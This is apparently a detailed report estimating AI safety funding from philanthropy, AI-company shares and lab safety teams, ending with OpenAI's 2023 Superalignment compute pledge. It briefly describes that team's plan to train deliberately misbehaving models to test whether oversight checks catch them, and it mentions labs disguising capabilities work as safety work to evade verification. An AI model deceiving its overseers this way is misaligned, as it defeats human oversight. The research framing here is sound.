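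Not all of the $34.33 million was certain to reach grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes $9.7 million, or 28%, as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, was pledged 25 cents per outside dollar, up to $696,000, and had to raise about $2.8 million by the end of September 2026 to collect it all. Matching pledges can therefore be paid a year later or not at all. When the fund announced the round, it had already paid out $6.15 million of the total as early "speculation grants", plus another $0.59 million in such grants outside the total.

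Annual totals for the fund also vary by source. Manifund reports that the fund's homepage lists $33 million for 2023, $41 million for 2024 and $35 million for 2025. The January 2025 overview found only $19.9 million for 2024 and classified $13.2 million of that as AI funding. The overview may have missed grants that the fund made outside its main round or published later.

The fund's main round in 2026 recommended $63.13 million. Tallinn supplied $34.10 million, almost exactly the size of his 2025 round, and Dustin Moskovitz supplied the other $29.03 million. The increase came entirely from Moskovitz, who already pays for most of Coefficient's grants.

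### Overlaps and omissions

Some money appears in more than one row of the survey. In 2025 the Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund, which has its own $6 million row. Regranting by organisations outside the survey causes the same overlap. The research group FAR.AI, for example, pays for its grants to academics from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*.

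In 2026, the Lightcone Commons platform creates more overlap between funders by letting them share evaluators and use a version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulated allocation process. Each funder can choose which evaluators to follow, bring its own, or pick organisations directly (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). Anyone giving away at least $100,000 in the year can join.

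The launch post named Tallinn ($10 million, if others matched it), Moskovitz (about $5 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund (about $2 million) among the first funders. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, but the survey has a row for its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, so some of the Long-Term Future Fund's last money may appear twice. The funders listed at launch, including two anonymous donors, offered about $24 million in all. The platform now expects to grant about $45 million, and outsiders can't tell who supplied the rest or whether those donors also appear elsewhere in the survey.

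The survey's table also leaves out some funders. The Future of Life Institute listed $7.08 million in grants for 2025. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, directed over $1 million to AI projects in that period. For 2025, these omissions are larger than the traceable overlaps.

A corrected total for 2025 would be about $507 million, compared with $566 million in the survey. It uses Coefficient's $351 million, counts only the AI part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, removes the $1.75 million overlap and adds the Future of Life Institute's grants. It still consists mostly of commitments, and it includes several funders' figures that could not be checked against a list of grants.

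### Grants that never reach a public list

Coefficient's public database omits the $160 million Resolution grant. Manifund found that it also omits the latest Redwood grant and a $10 million grant for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The three grants total at least $240 million, about as much as the database lists for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund in 2026.

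Longview publishes even less about its private Frontier AI Fund, which raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview offers the full report only to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. Keeping these reports private allows the funds to support confidential projects, according to *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025).

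This secrecy may help grantees, but outsiders can't check whether Longview's $60 million for 2025 meets the narrow definition, or whether its clients' grants also appear under another funder's name. Lightcone Commons had not publicly named its first grantees by 1 November 2026 either, although at least one recipient had announced its award.

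## Philanthropy that draws on AI company shares

Some of the largest potential sources of AI safety funding are unsold shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. But shares can't be used directly to pay salaries, and only part of their value reaches researchers, often years later.

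### How a share becomes a grant

When a private company sells new shares, the price sets a value for all the existing ones. An early holder can gain billions on paper without receiving any cash, and can lose them if the next buyers pay less.

Selling the shares is often the slowest step. Private companies usually restrict sales, so shareholders wait until the company arranges a sale to approved buyers or lists on a stock exchange. After a listing, insiders typically have to wait about six more months before they can sell. Selling a very large block may then push the price down.

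An American who sells shares that have risen from almost nothing can also owe 23.8% of the proceeds in federal tax, plus state tax in places such as California. Giving the shares to a charity before any sale avoids these taxes. For shares that don't trade publicly, American law also allows a much larger deduction for a gift to a donor-advised fund than for one to a typical private foundation, which gives donors of AI company shares a reason to choose these funds.

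The money can then sit for years. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year but sets no minimum for donor-advised funds. As with Buterin's endowment gift, the money should count as AI safety funding only once it is granted.

Choosing grantees takes time too. In May 2025, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on detecting pandemics, first talked to OpenAI staff who later joined the foundation. It announced a grant from the foundation in August 2026.

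These steps multiply together:

**yearly safety grants = value of the stake × part sold or donated × part left after tax × yearly payout rate × share going to AI safety**

Suppose an employee holds shares worth $10 million and puts half of them into a donor-advised fund. The fund pays out 10% a year, and half of that goes to AI safety. The fund then provides $250,000 in safety grants a year. If the employee sells the shares before donating and pays federal tax, the figure drops to about $190,000.

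### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, and its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth around $130 billion, according to Observer. The foundation has pledged $25 billion, without giving a date, for health and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for AI's risks. In the March 2026 note *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, board chair Taylor also promised at least $1 billion over the next year.

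The $1 billion pledge includes early spending towards the $25 billion pledge, but it also covers jobs and community programmes, which the larger pledge doesn't. Even if all of it counted, the foundation would need 25 years at $1 billion a year to meet the larger pledge. Taylor describes the first year as a ramp-up, so spending will probably rise, but $1 billion is less than 1% of the stake's value at the restructuring.

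Only part of the resilience money is for AI safety in the sense used here. *Resilience in the age of AI*, a June 2026 post by Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, lists four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and model safety. Model safety fits the narrow definition well. According to Taylor, it means independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems. Some of the work on cybersecurity and young people may fit the broad definition.

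Most of the amounts the foundation has announced are for other things. Its health grants pay for research on Alzheimer's disease and for open scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). Its community grants went first to 208 local nonprofits, then to health groups and a journalism institute, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 more recipients, including legal aid offices, arts groups and local newsrooms. The figure for jobs comes from an interview with Zaremba that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

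| Announced | Purpose | Amount | Part for model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Community nonprofits | $40.5m | None |
| Spring 2026 | Health groups and local journalism | $9.5m | None |
| April 2026 | Alzheimer's disease | $100m | None |
| June 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250m | None |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | over $130m | Not published |
| September 2026 | Health datasets | over $125m | None |
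| October 2026 | Community nonprofits | $50m | None |

The resilience grants make up about a fifth of the 2026 amounts. In June the foundation was still finalising them, and Zaremba named no recipients. The OpenAI Foundation's *News* page listed ten posts in late November, on subjects from city services to forecasts for farmers, but none about a round of model safety grants.

One resilience grant is public because the recipient, SecureBio, announced it. The $17.2 million is meant to cut the time between collecting a sample and spotting an outbreak from fourteen days to three. SecureBio also tests AI models for biological risks, which would count as AI safety under the narrow definition, but the grant is restricted to outbreak detection. The testing team has its own budget and leadership.

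No model safety grant from the restructured foundation is therefore on record. Based on figures in the September press report, the foundation had paid out just over a quarter of what it had approved across all its programmes. If it paid its resilience grants at the same rate, about $35 million had gone out across all four areas, which is a rough upper limit for model safety payments. Manifund's forecast of $250 million from the foundation in 2026 is far higher, but it extrapolates from the $130 million and the $1 billion target, so it includes resilience work outside model safety and money that may reach grantees later. For the narrow definition, it is better to enter zero for 2025 and a range for 2026.

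Before OpenAI's restructuring, its nonprofit gave much less, but most of the money went to AI safety. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports that it granted $7.6 million in 2024. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons* lists 22 grants, drawn from tax filings, that add up to the same amount. Kindora labels them 2025, but the matching total and Observer's account both point to 2024. By their stated purposes, 16 of the grants, worth $6.3 million or 82% of the total, were for AI safety. Fourteen of those 16 were "superalignment" awards from a programme that the company had launched, so also listing that programme under company grants would count them twice.

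### Anthropic's founders, staff and early investors

Anthropic has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation. Its shares reach charities through the people who hold them.

In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match their donations. A pledge to give away wealth sets no payment date and doesn't have to name a cause, so a founder could keep it by paying only for malaria nets. Some employees already give to safety organisations, including SecureBio.

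Several of Anthropic's early investors had funded AI safety before the company existed. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, also took part. All four appear in the last section's table of funders, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic.

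Giving that comes from Anthropic shares is hard to separate from other giving, because investors in a private company don't have to publish their sales and donors mix money from different sources. When Tallinn gives $34 million in a year, outsiders can't tell whether the money came from Skype, DeepMind, Anthropic or something else. These grants are already in the totals under the funders' names, so a separate entry for money from Anthropic investors would count them twice. Many gifts from founders and employees, by contrast, pass through donor-advised funds and may not appear on any list.

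### A model of future inflows

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a forum post, introduces a spreadsheet model for estimating how much of this wealth might reach AI safety in the strict sense. The model starts from Nan Ransohoff's rough estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets. It then applies filters much like those in the formula above: when holders can sell, how much of the proceeds they move into charitable vehicles, how fast those vehicles pay out, and which causes they choose. A final filter estimates how much money the field could use well.

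| Pool of shares | Starting value | Yearly funding for strict AI safety from 2028 | Yearly funding as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $221.5bn | $3.17bn | 1.4% |
| Anthropic founders | $78.3bn | $3.68bn | 4.7% |
| Anthropic employees | $10.9bn | Not in the main result | |

The OpenAI Foundation's pool is valued at 26% of about $852 billion, a much higher company valuation than the one at the restructuring. In the main scenario, funding for strict AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. It jumps because both large pools become sellable in the same year in the model. A fall in AI share prices that delayed one sale would probably delay the other, so neither source would do much to offset a bad year for the other.

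The result also depends heavily on how much of Anthropic the founders own. Each percentage point they hold adds about $326 million a year, which implies that the model uses a combined stake of roughly 11%. An error of two percentage points would change the result by more than the whole field received in 2025.

The model's weakest assumption is the share of the money that goes to AI safety. For the Anthropic founders, it assumes $3.68 billion a year, which is nearly all of a 5% payout from the pool, or almost half of a 10% payout, even if they sold and donated every share. Their pledge doesn't commit them to giving that much to AI safety. For the OpenAI Foundation, the model assumes $3.17 billion a year, far above anything the foundation has announced. If the foundation spent the $25 billion it has pledged over ten years, gave half to resilience and gave model safety a quarter of that half,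 model safety would receive about $310 million a year, a tenth of the model's figure. The foundation could pledge more, since $25 billion is only 11% of the pool, but its grants so far don't suggest that model safety will come first.

By contrast, the model's estimate of how much the field can absorb seems too low. It puts the amount the field can spend well in 2028 at $0.92 billion and leaves about $20 billion unspent between 2028 and 2032. Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, though part of that is for later years. The model also starts from $220 million of funding in 2025, less than half of the corrected $507 million in the last section. From the higher figure, the rise to $6.84 billion would be about 13-fold instead of 31-fold.

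PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario and not a forecast, and invites criticism of its inputs. The model is most useful for showing that the headline value of the shares determines little. Raising the employee pool from $10.9 billion to $60 billion brings total assets close to Ransohoff's estimate but doesn't change the main result, which excludes employees.

### Philanthropy or industry?

A grant from an Anthropic founder's foundation counts as philanthropy if analysts sort funding by who decides how to spend it, but as industry money if they sort it by where the wealth came from.

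One argument for the first rule is consistency. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, but nobody counts Coefficient's grants as social media money. The OECD's rule for venture capital likewise doesn't trace money back to the investors. Sorting by origin would also require private financial records to divide Tallinn's grants among Skype, DeepMind and his other investments.

The case for the second rule is that the money depends on the industry it is meant to make safer. If AI companies lose value, the labs' safety budgets and these donations could shrink together. Many of the donors still work at the company and may hesitate to fund research that could hurt it. A philanthropy column full of lab founders' money would mislead a reader who wants to know how much safety work is independent of the labs.

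The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify. It controls the company, so its grants aren't a corporate giving programme in the usual sense, and SecureBio says its grant doesn't limit what it can publish. But the foundation and the company have almost identical boards. When Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, the foundation said he would also sit on a committee that oversees safety across the company. A job listed under the foundation's *Open roles* involves managing relations with the company and securing computing credits and model access for the foundation's work. If the company donates the credits, they are an industry gift in kind. If the foundation buys them with money from its shares, the grant is philanthropic, but some of the money returns to OpenAI as revenue.

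Sorting money by who decides where it goes is the better rule for the main totals, because analysts can apply it from public records. Money from AI company shares should still have its own line within philanthropy wherever it can be identified, so that readers who care about independence can count it under industry instead. The company's matching of employee donations belongs under industry, since Anthropic gives up the shares even though the employee picks the charity. Grants that a lab makes directly, such as the $7.5 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, also belong there. For 2026, the choice of rule affects at most Manifund's $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation and an unknown amount from Anthropic's staff. If inflows as large as those in the model arrived, though, it would decide whether philanthropy or industry looked like the field's main funder.

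## Safety teams inside the AI companies, and how their cost is estimated

Most of what AI companies contribute to AI safety is work by their own staff. A grant to an outside group usually leaves a record with the recipient, but a company can keep private what it spends on its own researchers and on running their experiments on its own computers. Estimates therefore combine journalists' headcounts, guesses about pay and, since September 2026, one published figure for computing at Anthropic.

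### What the companies disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publish neither their safety budgets nor a regular count of their safety staff. Their system cards, the reports they release with new models, describe safety tests and results but generally not what the work cost.

Company accounts are of little help in estimating safety spending. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta each report research and development as one sum for the whole company, so their spending on AI safety can't be separated from other research. OpenAI's accounts are still private. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June and would probably list by early 2027.

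Anthropic disclosed far more about its finances than before in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October ahead of its first sale of shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's three main costs are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research would fall mostly under research and development, along with training new models. Anthropic shares a single pool of computing among training, research and customers, and does not disclose how much each uses.

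Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that to sound like a normal business, Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company seeking investors has a reason not to advertise research that earns no revenue, so a prospectus with little about safety work is weak evidence that the company spends little on it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing. In it, the company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

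Bloomberg's account differs. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes also gives the 6% but assigns the 12% to research led by AI, a separate quantity. The EconoTimes reading is more likely to be right because it includes dates and specifies what the percentage is a share of, but 12% for safety monitoring is still worth testing in an estimate.

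One week in July may not represent a year, and Anthropic itself decided what to count as safety work. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can check such figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Despite the figure's limits, a measured share is better evidence than a promise, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the computing it had then secured.

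### The Bloomberg headcount

The best-known recent estimate of safety staff comes from a Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson (2026) argued that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The count did not include Meta.

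Olson called her estimate rough, and Mentat describes her method as undisclosed. A list of "safety" roles could include alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, policing how customers use a product, or policy work. The narrow definition would exclude most people who police customer use, so 373 could be too high for a narrow total. It could also be too low if it missed researchers who split their time between safety and other work.

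The 3.4% share is harder to interpret than the count of 373, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and office staff. According to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026, hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall from nearly 5% to 2.5%.

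Safety teams can also shrink quickly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. A year-old headcount may therefore be badly out of date.

None of the four companies appears to have publicly responded to Olson's column. A company that thought her number, 373, was wrong could have published its own, but the lack of a response doesn't confirm that she was right.

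### The cost formula and the 2023 model

The standard way to turn a headcount into a cost is

**yearly cost = safety staff × salary × overhead multiplier + computing**

The overhead multiplier covers everything an employer pays on top of salaries, such as taxes, benefits and offices. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese applied the formula without the last term. He estimated what it would cost to run each company's safety team as a nonprofit, using these inputs from 2023:

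| Company | All employees | Safety staff | Salary | Cost per person | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6m–$15m |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9m–$20m |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2m–$32m |
| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2m–$5.5m |

McAleese's best estimate for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a small British company that works on alignment, was $32 million a year in total, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. As a rough check, multiplying the middle of each staff range by the cost per person gives $5 million for Google DeepMind, $7.5 million for OpenAI, $15 million for Anthropic and $3 million for Conjecture, or $30.5 million in all.

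The table's figure for Anthropic is inconsistent, since twice the $360,000 salary is $720,000, not $600,000. Correcting it would add about $3 million to the total, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The overall range of $19 million to $54 million is narrower than the range from adding the four companies' lowest figures (about $12 million) and their highest (about $73 million). McAleese built the model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that repeatedly draws random values for uncertain inputs, and all four companies rarely land at the same extreme in one draw. This narrowing is justified when the companies' errors are unrelated. If one mistake, such as a multiplier that is too low, affects every company, the true range is wider.

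As a rule of thumb, McAleese assumed that total costs are twice wages. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to a salary. To allow for offices, travel, events and computing as well, he looked at the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. The midpoint of these ratios is nearly 2.5, so his multiplier of 2 is somewhat low. The model would give about $26 million a year with MIRI's ratio and about $53 million with Redwood's.

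The two nonprofits probably differ because MIRI worked mainly on theory, which needs little computing, while Redwood runs experiments on AI models. A multiplier of 2 therefore includes the modest amount of computing a nonprofit can afford. McAleese thought his estimate was probably conservative because he expected companies like OpenAI to spend much more on computing than Redwood does.

### The model with 2026 inputs

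Updating the headcount alone greatly increases the estimate. McAleese's middle figures add up to about 60 people, while Olson counted 373. At McAleese's average cost of about $530,000 per person, 373 people would cost about $200 million a year. The two counts cover slightly different companies, since Olson's includes xAI and McAleese's includes Conjecture, but both of those companies had small teams.

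The companies do not publish what their safety researchers earn, so any estimate has to assume their pay. Employees also receive shares, which can be worth more than their salaries. A plausible figure for 2026 is $600,000 a year including shares, with a range from $350,000 (close to the 2023 figure for Anthropic) to $1 million.

MIRI's 1.6 is the best multiplier because the formula adds computing separately, and Redwood's ratio would count some of it twice. Even 1.6 may be too high for very well-paid staff, since an office or a health plan costs about the same whatever an employee earns.

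With these inputs, the 373 staff Olson counted at the four companies cost about $360 million a year (373 × $600,000 × 1.6). Anthropic's share is uncertain because Olson gives a combined figure of 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If half of the 170 worked at Anthropic, those 85 people would cost about $82 million a year.

Only Anthropic has published enough to estimate the cost of computing for safety work. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware subtracted $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $640 million for serving free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. If safety work used 6% of that, it cost about $356 million in six months, or about $710 million a year.

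This calculation assigns safety a proportional share of the cost of idle computers, because the company records the expense when capacity becomes available, whether or not anyone uses it. That seems fair, since safety researchers benefit from spare capacity as much as anyone else. The calculation also assumes that the company defined research and development in its September post much as Tom's Hardware did in its estimate. If the post left out some internal use of Claude, the 6% would apply to a smaller sum.

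Anthropic's estimated staff and computing costs total about $790 million a year. The next table shows how this estimate changes when one input varies at a time and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 85 | 50–170 | $760m | $870m |
| Pay | $600,000 | $350,000–$1m | $760m | $850m |
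| Overhead multiplier | 1.6 | 1.3–2 | $780m | $810m |
| Safety share of research computing | 6% | 2%–12% | $320m | $1.5bn |

The low figure of 2% would apply if only a third of what Anthropic calls safety work met the narrow definition. The high figure of 12% comes from Bloomberg's account. The range for computing is so wide that the estimate depends much more on what the company counts as safety research than on whether the headcount doubles. Computing makes up about 90% of the central estimate, so a model based only on staff and salaries leaves out most of the cost.

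Olson was therefore right that safety salaries are tiny next to the spending on more powerful systems. Anthropic's safety staff would cost less than 1% of what it spends on computing for research. But staff numbers are a poor guide to safety spending, because each safety researcher in this estimate uses about $8 million of computing a year. That figure is so large that the company may have more safety researchers than Olson counted, or its safety category may include large automated jobs that need few people.

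The total for all four companies is much less certain. Staff cost about $360 million. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI used no computing for safety, which cannot be true, the total would be about $1.1 billion. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used as much as Anthropic, it would be about $2.5 billion. Both figures leave out Meta. OpenAI's larger headcount doesn't mean that it uses more computing, and no public information shows whether the other labs come close to Anthropic's 6%.

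These figures are for 2026 and need adjusting before they are applied to earlier years. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts the company's 2025 computing bill at $7.3 billion. Research took at least 51% of computing in the first half of 2025, compared with 66% a year later. If safety already made up 6% of research computing, Anthropic spent roughly $230 million to $290 million on safety computing in 2025. That would be about half of the corrected $507 million that foundations and private donors gave that year, so one company's computing could change the balance between industry and philanthropy. Anthropic was far smaller in 2023, and the same method would give a much lower number for that year.

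### Comparison with a top-down figure

An analyst can also assume that a fixed percentage of a company's total costs goes to safety. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Doubling that gives about $34 billion for a year.

| Method | Anthropic, yearly |
|---|---|
| McAleese's model with 2023 inputs | $6.2m–$32m |
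| Staff only, with 2026 inputs | $82m |
| 1% of operating costs | $340m |
| Staff and computing, with 2026 inputs | $790m |
| 5% of operating costs | $1.7bn |

The staff-only estimate is a quarter of the lower top-down figure and a twentieth of the higher one. Including computing raises the estimate to about 2.3% of operating costs, which is between the two top-down figures.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods use the same accounts. Computing for research was about 35% of Anthropic's operating costs, and 6% of 35% is about 2%, so the result had to fall between 1% and 5%. The 1% and 5% figures are not based on evidence either. Top-down figures are mainly useful for catching mistakes. For example, an estimate of $15 million for Anthropic's safety spending in 2026 would be less than 0.05% of its costs, which is implausibly low for a company founded to work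 on AI safety.

Doubling the first half's costs also understates the year's total. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion in three months, nearly as much as in the previous six. If the fourth quarter cost the same, the year's total would be about $47 billion, and 1% to 5% of that is $470 million to $2.4 billion. Adjusted margins often leave out some expenses, such as stock pay, so the true costs may be higher. Safety spending would have grown at the same speed only if the 6% from July held through the autumn.

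### The boundary between safety and product work

Each of these estimates depends on which work is counted as safety work. Some work serves both safety and sales, and a company has a reason to label it whichever way suits its audience.

Dean and Larsen (2026) faced this problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* while designing a way to verify that labs had slowed down. They propose that each lab log every computing job, sort the jobs and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor check it. They count computing as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable in any way, even if it also improves safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

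Their rule suits their purpose, because a lab that wanted to evade a slowdown could otherwise hide capabilities work under a safety label. When used to add up safety funding, the rule gives a minimum. In their invented example of a disclosure, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research and 4% to other research, so other research is about 6% of all research computing. That matches Anthropic's reported share but doesn't confirm it.

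Training from human feedback, where people choose between a model's answers, is the hardest cost to classify as either safety or product spending. McAleese lists the technique among OpenAI's contributions to AI safety. But it also makes a chatbot pleasant and useful enough to sell, so a company with no interest in safety would still pay for it.

Suppose a lab spends $50 million a year on human feedback, and a tenth of the comparisons concern dangerous requests. An analyst who classifies spending by the technique's origins would count all $50 million as safety spending. One who counts only what the company would have saved if it cared only about sales might count $5 million. Dean and Larsen's rule would count none of it, because it treats the whole sum as capabilities work. The $5 million estimate is the most sensible in principle, but outsiders rarely have the figures to calculate it. A workable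 substitute is to leave out routine feedback training and count research on how it fails.

Labs run classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for misuse such as help with hacking. This everyday filtering counts as safety work under the broad definition but mostly not under the narrow one, which does include testing whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack. Filtering also has a commercial purpose, because without it a lab might not be able to release its strongest models.

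In Dean and Larsen's example, safeguard classifiers use 4% of all computing. If Anthropic's share were the same, they would cost it about $720 million a year, as much as its estimated spending on safety research, and the broad total would be nearly double the narrow one. Companies may also record these costs as part of serving customers, in which case an analyst who looks only at research spending would miss them.

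In August 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. At the pay and overhead used above, 150 people cost about $144 million a year, more than the estimate for the company's whole safety staff. Counting them as safety staff would nearly triple Anthropic's safety headcount in a month.

None of this spending counts under the narrow definition, unless some of the engineers work on evaluating dangerous capabilities or on alignment. Under the broad definition, the security engineers count, and the privacy engineers probably don't. The reliability engineers count if they make the model's behaviour more dependable, but not if they keep the website running. If the engineers were divided evenly among the three groups, the security engineers would add about $48 million in a full year, but only about a third of that in 2026, because the move came in August.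 The company's total spending may not have risen, since it was already paying these people to build products.

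## OpenAI's Superalignment compute pledge and Fast Grants

Outsiders could estimate a lab's safety spending much more easily if the lab pledged a share of its computing power to safety and reported how much it delivered. OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in July 2023. Within a year it had closed the team at the centre of the plan, and people familiar with the team's work told a reporter that the team never received close to the promised amount.

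### The announcement of July 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Existing training methods rely on people judging a model's behaviour, and Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail once people could no longer assess what models did.

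The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use very large amounts of computing power to have it do much of that research. It would look for a way to train models on tasks that people can't grade, and check whether the trained models behaved as intended. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether the checks caught them.

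OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superalignment, in addition to its existing safety work on products like ChatGPT. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as saying that a fifth of the company's computing "is not a small amount".

### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so computing power it bought later doesn't count. Some press reports left out this limit. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to mean a fifth of everything the company would buy in that time. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, a fifth of its July 2023 capacity would be 10% of the total after one year and about 1% after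 four.

"Secured" is also vague. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also capacity that a supplier had agreed to provide later.

The schedule caused confusion inside the company too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source familiar with the team's work who described three possible meanings: 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The source said OpenAI never told the team which one it meant. The research plan fits the last option fairly well, because the heaviest computing would start only once the automated researcher existed.

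It is also unclear whose work would count toward the pledge. OpenAI dedicated the computing to aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted experiments by groups other than the Superalignment team. Many readers, including Kahn, understood the pledge as a promise to that team.

OpenAI gave no number of chips or hours, no dollar value and no yearly targets, and it named nobody outside the company to check its progress.

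### A rough value in dollars

OpenAI didn't publish the cost of its computing in 2023, so any dollar value for the pledge depends on a guess at how much computing it had. Press reports put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI that January at about $10 billion, part of it as cloud computing. If half was cloud computing and OpenAI planned to use it over five years, the company had about $1 billion of computing a year. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, so the table also includes $500 million and $2 billion a year.

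On the higher reading, alignment gets a fifth of the July 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or $1 billion × 20% × 4 = $800 million. On the lower reading, it gets a fifth of one year's capacity spread over the four years, or $1 billion × 20% = $200 million.

| Yearly cost of the computing secured by July 2023 | 20% in each year | 5% in each year |
|---|---|---|
| $500m | $100m a year, $400m in all | $25m a year, $100m in all |
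| $1bn | $200m a year, $800m in all | $50m a year, $200m in all |
| $2bn | $400m a year, $1.6bn in all | $100m a year, $400m in all |

The pledge could therefore have been worth from $100 million to $1.6 billion. If "secured" covered the whole five-year supply, worth $5 billion on these assumptions, the pledged fifth would be worth $1 billion.

Even on the lower reading of the middle row, the compute pledge would have been worth $50 million a year, slightly more than the $46 million in AI safety grants that the January 2025 overview counted from Open Philanthropy for 2023. On the higher reading, OpenAI would probably have become the field's largest funder. Staff would have cost far less, about $15 million a year, based on the team's roughly 25 members when it closed and McAleese's 2023 figure of $600,000 per person at OpenAI.

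### The Fast Grants of December 2023

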